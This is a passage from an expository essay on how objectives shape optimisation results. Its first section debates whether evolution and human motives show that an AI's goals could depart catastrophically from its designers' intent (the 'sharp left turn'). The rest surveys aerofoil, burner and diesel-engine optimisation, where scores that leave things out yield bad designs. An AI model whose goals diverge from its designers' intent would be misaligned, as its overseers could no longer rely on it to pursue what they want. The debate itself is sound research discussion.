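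In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that humans do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things, which he hopes is uncontroversial. He also argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He accepts that there is more room for argument about the second claim.

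### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala objects that the analogy treats a measure of selection as its target. Just as selection acted on the moths' colour, it favoured particular traits in humans, including sexual desire, care for children and sociability. Most people still have these traits.

Sotala also disputes that contraception broke a link between human desires and reproduction. Family size has long varied with how useful children were. Foragers, who have to carry small children and feed them for years, have had smaller families than farmers, whose children can work early. Infanticide limited family size long before modern contraception. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In a 2022 study, 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so a large majority still had or wanted them. On his account, people have always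 weighed children against other things they want, and modern conditions have changed the weights.

A commenter called leogao accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion. Wild moths of a given colour, dark or light, spread when that colour helps them survive and reproduce, so the colours that selection favours are not arbitrary. The environment determines which colour is fit, whereas a breeder starts with a preferred colour and selects moths to match it. Reproduction is therefore closer to a constant target in the wild than any colour is. People still have their ancestral desires, but those desires now lead to fewer children, which is the failure that the analogy illustrates.

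In reply, Sotala accepts a weak form of the argument, that a motive produced by selection keeps operating in new conditions whether or not it still has the effects that made it spread. He rejects the stronger claim that human history is good evidence that an AI's behaviour will by default depart catastrophically from what its designers wanted. This distinction seems right, because the human example is enough to support the weak form, but a single species cannot show how often or how far such departures happen, and the stronger claim depends on having some idea of both.

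Whether evolution succeeded with humans also depends on what counts as success. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased evolution's measure of success, because humans became numerous instead of becoming too intelligent to reproduce. This shows that the gap between human motives and fitness has not been fatal so far, but not that the two match. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* adds that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do.

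### Two levels of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues against a prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly become far more general while the methods for keeping AI systems aligned fail. Supporters of this "sharp left turn" prediction point to how quickly human abilities outgrew anything natural selection had built directly.

Pope attributes that speed to an unusual mismatch between genetic evolution and learning. Selection changes the genome slightly once per generation, while brains learn constantly, and until culture developed, almost everything they learned died with them. At two updates a second for 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers do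 not train billions of learners from scratch and delete each one after a single adjustment to the outer search, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

He makes a related point about motives. A person alive today learned nothing in the ancestral environment. Selection there shaped the genome, and each brain then learns anew from its own surroundings. Ancient and modern people are therefore separately trained systems, although the analogy treats humans as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. Comparing them does not show how one trained system behaves when its inputs change, which is the worry in the red-door example.

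Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about AI in this respect. He compares it to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, and says other manufacturers can learn nothing from it. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since the mechanism nearly always differs somewhat. A reply in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post defends the analogy as an example of two situations that look alike but have completely different causes.

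Pope's account of the mechanism is a strong reason not to infer the speed of AI progress from human history, but it is less decisive about motives. Selection on results can only favour whatever produced those results at the time, whether the search has one level or two. The comparison with humans is closest for evolutionary algorithms that have both levels, which select neural networks that then learn during their own trials. It does not apply to a search over wing shapes, because a wing has no motives that could differ from its score.

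## Aerofoil design under different objectives

When a search over wing shapes ends at a bad design, the cause must be the score, the constraints, how the shape is described or the search method. Studies of aerofoils, the cross-sections of wings, help separate these causes. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) minimised drag at one flight condition and got an aerofoil that performed better there and worse elsewhere. His optimiser was gradient-based, not evolutionary. It calculated how drag changed with each design variable and adjusted the variables to reduce it.

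In *A comparative evaluation of genetic and gradient-based algorithms applied to aerodynamic optimization* (2008), Zingg, Nemec and Pulliam later ran a genetic algorithm and a gradient-based one on the same problems, and both reached almost the same scores. This suggests that the objective was mostly responsible for Drela's bad aerofoils, and that an evolutionary algorithm would eventually produce them too.

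### One point on the drag polar

Lift is the part of the air's force that acts at right angles to the airflow, and drag is the part that acts along it. Engineers usually state both as coefficients, which adjust for wing size, airspeed and air density. In level flight lift must equal weight, so an aircraft that slows down needs a higher lift coefficient. Slowing by about 18 per cent raises the required coefficient by 50 per cent. A drag polar is a graph of drag coefficient against lift coefficient, and a good aerofoil has low drag across the full range of lift coefficients that the aircraft uses.

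Drela started from the DAE-11, an aerofoil he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. Each design variable was the height of one wave added to the surface. The first few waves change the overall shape, and later ones add finer and finer detail. The one-point objective was

*F* = *D*(1.25)

where *D*(1.25) is the drag coefficient at a lift coefficient of 1.25.

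With 40 variables and no limits on the shape, the aerofoil soon became very thin, with a trailing edge that nobody could build. Drela had expected this and added constraints. He fixed the thickness at two positions and the angle of the trailing edge, and he required a rounded nose because the search otherwise made a chisel-like one. He also had to fix the pitching moment, the tendency of the air to twist the wing nose-down, because the search kept making it stronger, which would have required a heavier wing. He needed several attempts to find a suitable set of constraints.

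With the constraints in place, drag at the chosen lift value fell by 13 per cent. But the polar had a sharp notch at that value, which narrowed as Drela allowed more variables. Adding variables improved the score but made the aerofoil less useful in practice.

The cause was a small bump on the surface. On a slow aerofoil like this one, the thin layer of air next to the surface flows smoothly at first, then separates from it, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. This traps a pocket of nearly still air, called a separation bubble, under the layer. The air mixes as the layer reattaches, which causes drag. The bump filled the bubble and rose just far enough to meet the separated layer as it turned turbulent, so the layer reattached with little mixing.

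The bump is fixed, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the boundary layer is still smooth when it reaches the bump and separates there, forming a larger bubble than the original aerofoil had. At higher lift, the layer turns turbulent well ahead of the bump, which raises friction and soon leads to stall.

Drela blames how the problem was formulated, since the optimiser correctly minimised what he asked it to. Drag at every other lift value was missing from the score, much like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

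### Two and six sampled conditions

The obvious remedy is a multi-point objective, which combines drag at several operating conditions. Drela first used the two ends of the aircraft's expected range:

*F* = ⅓*D*(1.0) + ⅔*D*(1.5)

He chose the weights by experience, giving more weight to the upper end because it mattered more. The search produced two bumps, one for each bubble position, and a polar with two notches. He then sampled six lift values from 0.8 to 1.6, slightly beyond the expected range, with weights rising from 5/45 to 10/45.

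| Lift values sampled | Free variables | Bumps | Result compared with the DAE-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | Worse in practice |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Still worse, but by less |
| Six from 0.8 to 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, ignoring the effect of the bumps |

Between the sampled values, there was still no bump in the right place, so the air reattached in a valley and drag rose. Drela calls the six-bump design a "rather silly" solution that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen. The design also had a strongly curved trailing edge and hollows that would have been hard to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft. To get a buildable aerofoil, he would have had to add more constraints and run the search again.

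### A faster aerofoil and its constraints

Drela's other example was the RAE-2822, an aerofoil for flight near the speed of sound. At Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound), the air over part of this aerofoil moves faster than sound and then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which adds drag. He held the lift coefficient at 0.733.

Drela first set a minimal structural requirement by fixing the aerofoil's thickness at one position, 35 per cent of the way back. Drag fell by 40 per cent, but the aerofoil became thin on either side of that position. This shape was unsuitable for an airliner, whose main load-carrying structure, the spar box, takes up a wide part of the wing. He then replaced the thickness rule with a limit on how far the spar box would stretch under bending, which works roughly like a rule for average thickness.

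The next run cut the drag coefficient by 37 per cent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and removed the shock. The gain was again mainly near the sampled condition. At lower Mach numbers, the new aerofoil had considerably more drag than the original. Above Mach 0.74, a strong shock formed and drag rose quickly. The underside also had a deep hollow in front of the spar box, where no constraint applied.

When Drela sampled Mach 0.68 as well as 0.74, the aerofoil developed two small bumps, one at each shock position, and showed no improvement above Mach 0.74. With four Mach numbers up to 0.76, he got an aerofoil that he considered an attractive improvement on the RAE-2822. It could fly faster before drag rose sharply, and its bumps were much milder than those on the slow aerofoil, although the hollow remained.

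Drela concludes that a designer using an optimiser still works by trial and error, but adjusts the problem instead of the shape. He adds that only a designer with long experience of similar problems can know the right objective and constraints at the outset. His evidence comes from one engineer's work on two aerofoils, and he judged the new shapes by simulation rather than in a wind tunnel. But the faults were large, and he could trace each one to something the score or a constraint had left out.

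### How many conditions are enough?

According to Drela, the number of sampled conditions must grow in proportion to the number of design variables. More variables allow finer details, which can improve the flow over a narrower range of conditions, so the samples must be closer together. The number of steps his optimiser needed also grew with the number of variables, so ten times as many variables would require roughly a hundred times as many flow simulations.

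In *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved the rule that a designer with *m* free variables needs at least *m* + 1 sampled conditions to avoid optimising only for those conditions. With fewer, there is always some change to the shape that makes almost no difference at any sampled condition but can noticeably reduce drag at another.

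A toy aerofoil with one variable *b* shows the idea. Suppose that

drag at low speed = 10 + *b*²

drag at high speed = 10 + (1 − *b*)²

If the objective samples only low speed, the search ends at *b* = 0, where drag is 10 at low speed and 11 at high speed. Moving *b* to 0.1 would add just 0.01 at low speed and save 0.19 at high speed, but the score doesn't include that saving. If the objective gives both speeds equal weight, the search ends at *b* = 0.5, where drag is 10.25 at both speeds. Moving *b* to 0.6 would then save 0.09 at high speed but add 0.11 at low speed, a net increase in drag.

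The theorem gives a minimum number of conditions. It does not show that *m* + 1 conditions are enough to make a good aerofoil, or how much improvement is missed with fewer.

### The same problems with a genetic algorithm

Zingg and colleagues gave their two algorithms the same shape description, flow equations and constraints. The genetic algorithm usually had a population of 32 and selected parents in tournaments of three. The gradient-based algorithm used the adjoint method, which calculates the objective's slope for every design variable at once and takes no more computation than one extra flow simulation.

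Problems A, B and C asked for the highest ratio of lift to drag at Mach 0.25, and differed only in the number of design variables. Both algorithms minimised

*J* = drag/lift + 0.05*T*

where *T* is a penalty for being thinner than a set minimum at any of six positions. Problem D minimised drag at a fixed lift coefficient over four Mach numbers, with the same Mach numbers, weights and lift value as Drela's four-point run. Problem E asked for the Pareto front between high lift and low drag.

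| Problem | Variables | Evaluations, gradient | Evaluations, genetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lift ÷ drag | 9 | 52 | 2,745 | 53 |
| B: lift ÷ drag | 19 | 88 | 7,357 | 84 |
| C: lift ÷ drag | 35 | 246 | 46,036 | 187 |
| D: drag at four Mach numbers | 9 | 480 | 101,424 | 211 |
| E: lift against drag | 11 | 2,438 | 11,937 | 5 |

For problems A, B and C, these are the numbers of evaluations needed to achieve 99 per cent of the possible improvement. The genetic algorithm got close to the optimum fairly quickly and then slowed down. It needed only seven times as many evaluations as the gradient-based algorithm to achieve 90 per cent of the improvement on problem A. Zingg and colleagues put the ratio at between 5 and 200 across all the problems and levels of precision.

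The two algorithms' final scores were nearly identical. On problem A, the inverse of *J*, which is roughly the ratio of lift to drag, reached 55.96 with the gradient-based algorithm and 55.95 with the genetic one. On problem C, the figures were 59.44 and 59.31. On problem D, the two algorithms produced aerofoils with almost the same lift and drag at all four Mach numbers.

The optimum changed with the number of variables used to describe the shape. With 19 variables instead of 9, the gradient-based algorithm's score rose from 55.96 to 58.48, and the lower surface developed two hollows, one on each side of the point where the main thickness requirement applied. Drela's rule about thickness at a single position had failed in much the same way. The genetic algorithm reached 58.41 on this problem. Zingg and colleagues suggest that constraining the cross-sectional area would improve the shape.

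### How far the comparison goes

Different aerofoils can score almost equally. Pulliam, Nemec and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Evolutionary (Genetic) Algorithm and Adjoint Methods*, described an earlier version of problem E. When lift and drag had equal weight, the gradient-based algorithm settled on an angle of attack of 0.17 degrees and the genetic one on 0.43. The trailing edges also differed, and the two differences nearly cancelled out, giving lift coefficients of 0.507 and 0.508 and almost equal drag coefficients. When designs score this similarly, the search method influences which one is returned.

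At one setting in problem E, the genetic algorithm appeared to beat the true optimum, with a weighted score of 0.0149 against 0.0157, where lower is better. Zingg and colleagues explain that the flow simulation had not fully converged for the genetic algorithm's aerofoil, so its score was wrong. This is a small example of selection favouring a design because of an error in its score.

The ratios of computing effort are rough because Zingg and colleagues used default settings for both algorithms and counted each slope calculation as one evaluation, although it usually took less than half as much computation as a flow simulation. The genetic algorithm can also test a whole generation at once on parallel processors, which narrows the gap in waiting time. It needs no slopes, so engineers can attach it to existing simulation software with little extra programming, and it handles non-numerical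 choices better. Zingg and colleagues recommend the genetic algorithm for early design work, where simulations take less computation and rough answers are good enough.

In all five problems, the score varied smoothly with the design and apparently had a single important peak. Zingg and colleagues argue that tight constraints make this common in engineering. On a landscape with many peaks, the two algorithms could easily converge to different designs.

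The comparison also did not test for Drela's bumps. It is reasonable to expect a genetic algorithm to produce them, because they improve the score that both algorithms optimise. But bumps are fine details that require many variables, and genetic algorithms are slowest at this kind of refinement. A designer with a limited budget might stop the run before the bumps appeared and so get a more practical aerofoil.

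### Constraints and penalties

Drela enforced his constraints exactly, so the search could never exchange pitching moment for lower drag. Zingg and colleagues instead added penalties to the score. In problem D, the objective at each Mach number was

*J* = (1 − lift/0.733)² + 0.1(1 − drag/0.013)² + *T*

where lift and drag are coefficients. The drag target of 0.013 was deliberately out of reach, so the search always had a reason to reduce drag further.

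A penalty of this kind allows small violations. Suppose an aerofoil has exactly the target lift and a drag coefficient of 0.017. Reducing lift by 1 per cent raises *J* by 0.0001, while reducing drag by 1 per cent lowers it by about 0.0008. If a little less lift brings a little less drag, the design with the lowest *J* therefore has slightly less than the target lift. Zingg and colleagues note that their runs did not meet the target precisely, and they corrected the angle of attack before plotting the final drag curves.

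A heavier weight on lift would shrink this error but not remove it. In Doncieux's terms, the penalty is a goal refiner, because it changes the optimum. Designers can also use constraints for flight conditions in which a wing only has to be acceptable. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* uses objectives for normal operating conditions and constraints for the others. As long as the aerofoil meets the constraints, those other conditions take no weight away from normal flight in the score.

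### Averaging over a range of speeds

Engineers knew about the problem of optimising for one condition long before Drela's paper. *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, by Padula and Li, describes 1977 work by Hicks and Vanderplaats in which minimising drag at Mach 0.75 increased it at Mach 0.70.

A robust objective tries to avoid this by scoring the whole range of conditions. One version minimises expected drag:

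∫ *D*(*M*) *p*(*M*) d*M*

Here *D*(*M*) is the drag coefficient at Mach number *M*, and *p*(*M*) describes how likely the aircraft is to fly at that Mach number. The formula matches the goal better than drag at a single speed. But no one can simulate every Mach number, so the integral is approximated by a weighted sum over a few of them, which is again a multi-point objective.

Li and colleagues conclude that minimising the worst drag in the range, like minimising a weighted sum, can produce aerofoils that do well only at the sampled speeds. They prove that, for a chosen finite set of Mach numbers, the two objectives have the same solutions under certain conditions, provided the weights match.

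Padula and Li changed the search as well as the objective. They used 20 design variables and only four Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8, far fewer than the 21 that the theorem requires. In some runs they drew new Mach numbers at every step, so that the optimiser could not keep improving performance at the same four while worsening it at others. They also limited the improvement sought at each step and made the smallest change to the shape that would achieve it. Some runs also required drag to fall at every sampled Mach number.

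Padula and Li checked drag at 24 Mach numbers and found that all the settings produced smooth aerofoils with less drag over the whole range. Redrawing the samples made little difference, and they attribute the smooth shapes mainly to the limits on each step. So with the same few samples, the rules for changing the shape determined whether the result was usable. The theorem still holds, because it establishes only that a better compromise exists, not that a search must end at a jagged shape.

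In a related report, Li and Padula say they tested their strategy on advanced aerofoils from experienced designers, and that it produced shapes as good as or better than any from traditional methods. This is encouraging, although it is the developers' own assessment.

Evolutionary algorithms can use random samples too. *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, used a genetic algorithm that scored aerofoils at randomly drawn flight speeds. The resulting aerofoil was no better than the one from multi-point optimisation at the design conditions, but it had at least 32 per cent less drag at other conditions. Random sampling also makes the scores noisy. With elitism, an aerofoil that happened to draw favourable speeds could stay in the population undeservedly unless the algorithm retested it.

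### Scoring range instead of drag

Another approach is to replace drag with something closer to what an airline wants. For a jet aircraft in cruise, the distance it can fly on a given amount of fuel is roughly proportional to

*M* × lift/drag

Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, used this as the objective and made the Mach number a design variable. The wing had to carry a fixed weight, so flying faster meant a lower lift coefficient. It also had to keep at least its original volume. They used a swarm method, in which a population of candidates moves through the space of designs without breeding. Their simulations ignored air friction, so the only drag came from shock waves.

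A comparison run that minimised drag at Mach 0.75 alone cut the drag coefficient from 0.0234 to 0.0011. Adding Mach 0.73 to the objective gave 0.0012 at both speeds but took twice the computation. Both aerofoils did poorly under other conditions. Their drag coefficient at the design Mach number varied by up to 0.02 depending on the aircraft's weight, many times the optimised value.

A theorem by Cathleen Morawetz helps to explain the poor results. When the flow around an aerofoil is partly faster than sound but free of shocks, a small change in Mach number produces a shock. An aerofoil designed to have no shock at one speed is therefore unusually sensitive to changes in speed, and allowing a weak shock at the design speed can be a better compromise.

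The range objective did not deliver that compromise at first. For the lightest aircraft tested, the search chose Mach 0.691 and a lift coefficient of 0.75, and the aerofoil was again shock-free. The objective had left out induced drag, the extra drag that any wing of finite span incurs by producing lift. A two-dimensional simulation does not include it, so flying slowly with high lift looked almost free. Poole and colleagues added a term for it:

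*M* × lift/(drag + *κ* × lift²)

With *κ* set to 0.1, the search chose Mach 0.794 and a lift coefficient of 0.57, and accepted a shock. The effect on the scores is large:

| Aerofoil and speed optimised for | Range score without induced drag | Range score with induced drag |
|---|---|---|
| Range without induced drag | 287.9 | 8.9 |
| Range with induced drag | 238 | 13.1 |

The design that scored best without induced drag is about a third worse once the score includes it. A *κ* of 0.1 represents a short, broad wing, with a span about three times its average chord (the distance from front to back). For a long, narrow wing, *κ* was 0.015, and the term was generally too small to lead the search to a design with a shock. The remedy therefore depends on the designer setting *κ* correctly.

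When Poole and colleagues tested the aerofoils over a range of Mach numbers with *κ* at 0.1, those optimised for range had less drag than the original at every speed and achieved greater range than those optimised for drag. The greater range is partly expected, since the search optimised the same measure used in the test, but the lower drag is more independent evidence of improvement. Each evaluation needed only one flow simulation, as in one-point optimisation.

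A fuller study by the same team, *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (2018), also found that a range objective needs the induced-drag term to be effective. The optimised designs tended towards higher Mach numbers and lower lift coefficients, and designs with shocks had better overall range across the operating conditions.

*Range-Based Problem with Varying Design Point for Transonic Aerodynamic Wing Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2026) extended the approach to whole wings, using a gradient-based optimiser and again ignoring air friction. Wings optimised for range behaved similarly to those optimised for a multi-point objective that included a high-speed condition, but they performed well over a wider region and were less sensitive to changes in speed and lift. On heavier aircraft, the shock moved towards the back of the wing,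 which Poole and colleagues say designers can manage by constraining the pitching moment.

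## Tuning burners, engines and antennas

The aerofoil studies combined drag at several speeds into one score, using weights that the designer chose. Weights are harder to choose for burners and engines, because their goals have no common unit. For example, it isn't obvious how much extra vibration to accept for a gram less pollution. The scores also often come from measurements on hot, noisy machines, which give a slightly different reading each time. Either problem can change where the search ends, and engineers have developed selection rules to deal with both.

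### Emissions against pulsation

In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm for the Optimization of Noisy Combustion Processes*, Büche, Stoll and colleagues (2002) tuned the burner of a stationary gas turbine by varying the rates at which fuel entered it through a set of jets. The two objectives were to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air, and to reduce pulsation, the pressure fluctuations of the flame, which shorten the turbine's life. Past a certain point, reducing either emissions or pulsation increases the other.

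The search ran on an industrial test set-up because suitable models are scarce for many real processes. An experiment gives the result at one setting but not how the result changes with the settings, which rules out the adjoint method that worked well for aerofoils. The search produced a set of burner settings with lower emissions and pulsation, each a different compromise between the two.

Paschereit and Schuermans (2005), in *Combustion instability suppression by active control of the burner mixing profile*, did similar work with two kinds of fuel control. One had eight valves that each adjusted the flow to a single injector. The other had 16 valves that could only switch injectors on or off, which allows 65,536 combinations. They selected one of the compromises the algorithm found, which cut NOx by 30 per cent and kept pulsation at the level of the standard burner. Images of the light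 from the flame showed that it now released heat more evenly, which gives a physical explanation for the improvement and makes it less likely to be a measurement error.

### Dominance and weighted sums

Both teams selected designs by dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other design dominates.

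Suppose a burner has four possible settings, and lower values are better:

| Setting | NOx | Pulsation | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |

B dominates D, because it is better on both objectives. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so those three form the front.

An operator who wants to avoid both extremes would choose B, but no weighted sum will. If NOx has weight *w* and pulsation has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are

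A: 9 − 8*w*

B: 6

C: 1 + 8*w*

The scores of A and C always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or less and beats B. Changing the weights only switches the winner between C and A. On a graph, B lies above the straight line between A and C. If B were at (4, 4), it would lie below the line and win for any *w* between 0.375 and 0.625.

Other formulas do select B. It has the lowest score if the score is the larger of the two values or the sum of their squares (72 for B, 82 for A and C). Minimising NOx among settings with a pulsation of 7 or less also selects B. Choosing any of these rules, like choosing weights, involves a judgement about which compromise is best.

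Selection by dominance leaves that decision until the search is over. Büche and colleagues started from an existing method that archives designs that no other tested design dominates. A person then chooses a design from the archive after seeing the available compromises. *Meta-heuristic algorithms in car engine design* (Tayaraninajaran, Yao and Xu, 2015) states that most optimisation problems in engine design involve several conflicting objectives, so the aim is to find a set of non-dominated designs instead of one best design.

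Rahat, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimisation of Coal-Fired Boiler Combustion Systems*, criticise an earlier boiler study that minimised unburned coal subject to a fixed limit on NOx, because it found one setting and missed the rest of the trade-off. An operator who has to meet a legal limit may need only that setting, but it doesn't show how much coal a slightly stricter limit would waste.

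### How one lucky reading can survive

Unlike a fixed simulation error, measurement noise varies from one reading to the next, but elitism can make its effects permanent.

For example, suppose that 1,000 burner settings all emit 10 units of NOx and that each reading has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest reading will be about 6.76. If the algorithm keeps that reading and never measures the setting again, a new setting that emits 9 units has about 1 chance in 80 of reading lower, and one that emits 8 has about 1 chance in 9. The setting with the 6.76 reading could easily survive to the end of the run.

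Under this rule, the search minimises the lowest reading a setting happens to produce, rather than its average emissions. This favours erratic settings. A setting that averages 11 units with a standard deviation of 3 has about an 8 per cent chance of a reading below 6.76, compared with 0.06 per cent for a steady setting that averages 10. Elitism and noise together therefore favour the setting with higher average emissions, even though the written objective is the same for both.

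Outliers do more damage when there are two objectives. If a sensor fails and records a setting as (0, 0), that setting dominates A, B, C and D. An ordinary archive would keep only the failed measurement.

Averaging several readings of each candidate would reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many tests. Büche and colleagues instead retest selected designs. A second reading of the lucky setting would be 10 on average, so replacing the first reading with it removes the setting's unfair advantage. The old reading has to be discarded, or at least averaged with the new one, because keeping the better of the two would make the problem worse.

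They also gave each stored design a limited lifetime. A design that dominates much of the archive gets a shorter one, so the faulty (0, 0) reading would be among the first to expire. Good designs can return after a new test. But a truly excellent design also gets a short lifetime, and an unlucky second reading may remove it. Büche and colleagues report that their changes made convergence faster and more robust on test functions.

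Limited lifetimes also help on a real machine because conditions such as the air temperature may drift during a run, so a reading that was accurate in the morning can be wrong by the afternoon. Retesting updates the reading, whereas averaging several readings taken in quick succession would not.

### Retesting only when the order is in doubt

Combustors can also suffer from thermoacoustic instability, in which pressure waves disturb the flame and the changing flame strengthens the waves. *Evolutionary optimization of feedback controllers for thermoacoustic instabilities* (Hansen, Niederberger and colleagues, 2008) describes controllers that sense the pressure and adjust secondary fuel injectors to counteract the waves. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the size and direction of its random changes, tuned the controllers while the combustor was running.

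*A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization* (2009) describes the method more fully. CMA-ES selects by rank, so noise affects selection only if it changes the order of the candidates. The algorithm therefore measures a few candidates again and checks how far their ranks move. If they move a lot, it measures for longer or makes larger random changes, so that the real differences between candidates stand out.

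Larger changes help because noisy readings then rank the candidates correctly more often. Suppose the score to minimise is *x*², the error in each reading has a standard deviation of 1, and one candidate is at the optimum, *x* = 0. If a second candidate is at 0.1, the readings put the two in the right order only 50.3 per cent of the time. If it is at 1, the order is right 76 per cent of the time, and if it is at 2, the order is almost always right.

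As an evolution strategy approaches the optimum, its candidates become more alike, and selection among them becomes close to random. The strategy may then keep reducing its step size and stop in the wrong place. The new method prevents this premature convergence whatever the distribution of the measurement errors. It also needs few extra measurements, which matters on a running combustor. But its larger steps make it harder to settle exactly on the optimum.

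### Boilers and burners scored by fitted models

Rahat and colleagues know of no attempt to optimise a coal-fired boiler through physical experiments, which they attribute to the cost and risk of testing settings on a working plant. But simulation can be slow. In one earlier study of a 600-megawatt boiler, each simulation took 14 hours on an eight-core machine, and the genetic algorithm needed thousands of them, so the search took several weeks even on a 52-node cluster.

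They instead collected 654 sets of readings over five days of normal operation at the Jianbi power plant in China. They used these readings to fit two surrogate models, approximations that predict NOx and unburned coal from 16 control settings with little computation. Both were Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty with each prediction. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the best trade-offs using a probabilistic form of dominance.

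For instance, suppose setting X is predicted to produce 300 parts per million of NOx and 1.8 per cent unburned coal, and setting Y 310 parts per million and 1.9 per cent. If the predictions are exact, X dominates Y. But if the predictions have standard deviations of 10 for NOx and 0.1 for coal, X has a 76 per cent chance of being better on each objective and, if the errors are independent, only a 58 per cent chance of being better on both. An algorithm that ignored the uncertainty would discard Y on this weak evidence.

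*Surrogate-Based Multiobjective Design Optimization of a Hydrogen Burner* (2025) used a genetic algorithm to optimize the shape of a burner for pure hydrogen. Hydrogen contains no carbon, but burning it in air still produces NOx, and measures that reduce NOx often lower the flame temperature too. The researchers wanted both low NOx and a high temperature. They tested six dimensions of the burner in flow simulations, found that four of them mattered, and fitted a cubic formula to further simulations for the algorithm to search.

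They picked three designs from the Pareto front: one for the lowest NOx, one for the highest temperature and one for balance. One of the Pareto-optimal designs had 29.6 per cent less NOx and a 7.8 per cent higher temperature than the original burner. Both objectives could improve because the original burner was not on the front, and the trade-off between them applies only along the front.

The NOx result is more convincing than the temperature result. In earlier work, the simulation differed from experiments by less than 2 per cent for NOx and about 5 per cent for temperature. An average error of 5 per cent is large next to a gain of 7.8 per cent, although some of the error may affect the old and new burners equally. The genetic algorithm also searched a formula fitted to the simulations, which added another layer of approximation.

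### Diesel engines

Another way to handle conflicting goals is a merit function, which combines emissions and fuel consumption in one number. A simple example is

merit = 1/(*N*² + *S*² + *F*)

where *N* and *S* are NOx and soot divided by their targets, and *F* is fuel consumption divided by that of the original engine. Squaring the emissions changes the priorities as the search proceeds. If all three start at 1, cutting NOx by 10 per cent reduces the sum in brackets by 0.19, and cutting fuel consumption by 10 per cent reduces it by 0.10. Once NOx has fallen to a third, soot to a half and fuel consumption to 0.85, a further 10 per cent cut in NOx reduces the sum by only 0.02. The same cut in fuel consumption reduces it by 0.085, so the search now gains more by saving fuel.

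Those reductions match the results of one search. In *Simultaneous Reduction of Engine Emissions and Fuel Consumption Using Genetic Algorithms*, Senecal and Reitz (2000) first tested a genetic algorithm on a mathematical function with several peaks and a known optimum. They then applied it to a simulated heavy-duty diesel engine and varied six inputs. These described the timing, pressure and pattern of fuel injection, the air pressure and the share of exhaust gas fed back into the engine.

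*Building better engines through natural selection* (Mattmiller, 2000), a University of Wisconsin–Madison news article, describes the procedure. Each generation had only five candidates. The first consisted of four random designs and the best known one, and the two fittest became parents. The search needed 200 to 250 evaluations. The final design produced a third as much nitric oxide and half as much soot as the best available technology, and used 15 per cent less fuel.

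The simulation could have overrated the design, so the team needed to test it on a real engine. Senecal (2000), in *Development of a Methodology for Internal Combustion Engine Design Using Multi-Dimensional Modeling*, reports that the simulation agreed well with laboratory results when the team tested one of the optima it had found. He also ran searches that allowed up to 50 per cent recirculated exhaust gas. These found designs with very low predicted emissions, but predictions at such high levels of recirculated gas are less well supported because they go beyond the range of the experimental data.

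Other members of Reitz's group took the score directly from an engine. Yun and Reitz (2003), in *An Experimental Study on Emissions Optimization Using Micro-Genetic Algorithms*, tuned a high-speed diesel engine in this way, with these results:

| Emission, grams per kilowatt-hour | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 3.75 | 0.48 | 87% |
| Particulates | 0.52 | 0.12 | 77% |

These figures avoid the problem of an inaccurate simulation, but they do not show that the genetic algorithm was responsible, because another method might have found the same settings. In *Experimental Optimization of a Heavy-Duty Diesel Engine Using Automated Genetic Algorithms*, Thiel, Klingbeil and Reitz compared the algorithm at one speed and load with a response-surface method, which tests a planned set of settings and fits a smooth curve to the results. Both methods found similar optimal settings.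 As in Zingg and colleagues' aerofoil comparison, this suggests that the objective and the engine mostly determined the result.

The search settings can matter more on other engine problems. Mansfield, Chakrapani and colleagues (2022) varied the settings of a genetic algorithm that minimised fuel consumption under a limit on NOx. Some runs converged to within 1 per cent of the lowest possible consumption, and others stopped 14 per cent above it. The number of iterations ranged from 10 to 3,000. The number of genes and the mutation rate had the largest effects, and the results became more sensitive to the settings as the NOx limit tightened from 4,500 to 1,000 parts per million. No group of settings was best for every engine and limit. A manufacturer that accepted the first converged result could therefore lose a lot of fuel economy even with the right objective.

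Drela's problem with designs tuned to one flight condition only partly applies to engines, because an engine's control unit can change the injection timing with speed and load, while a wing keeps its shape. Tayaraninajaran and colleagues explain that engineers usually optimise the settings for each combination of speed and torque separately and then join the results into a map. Abrupt jumps between neighbouring settings are undesirable, so choosing a smooth map is a separate optimisation problem.

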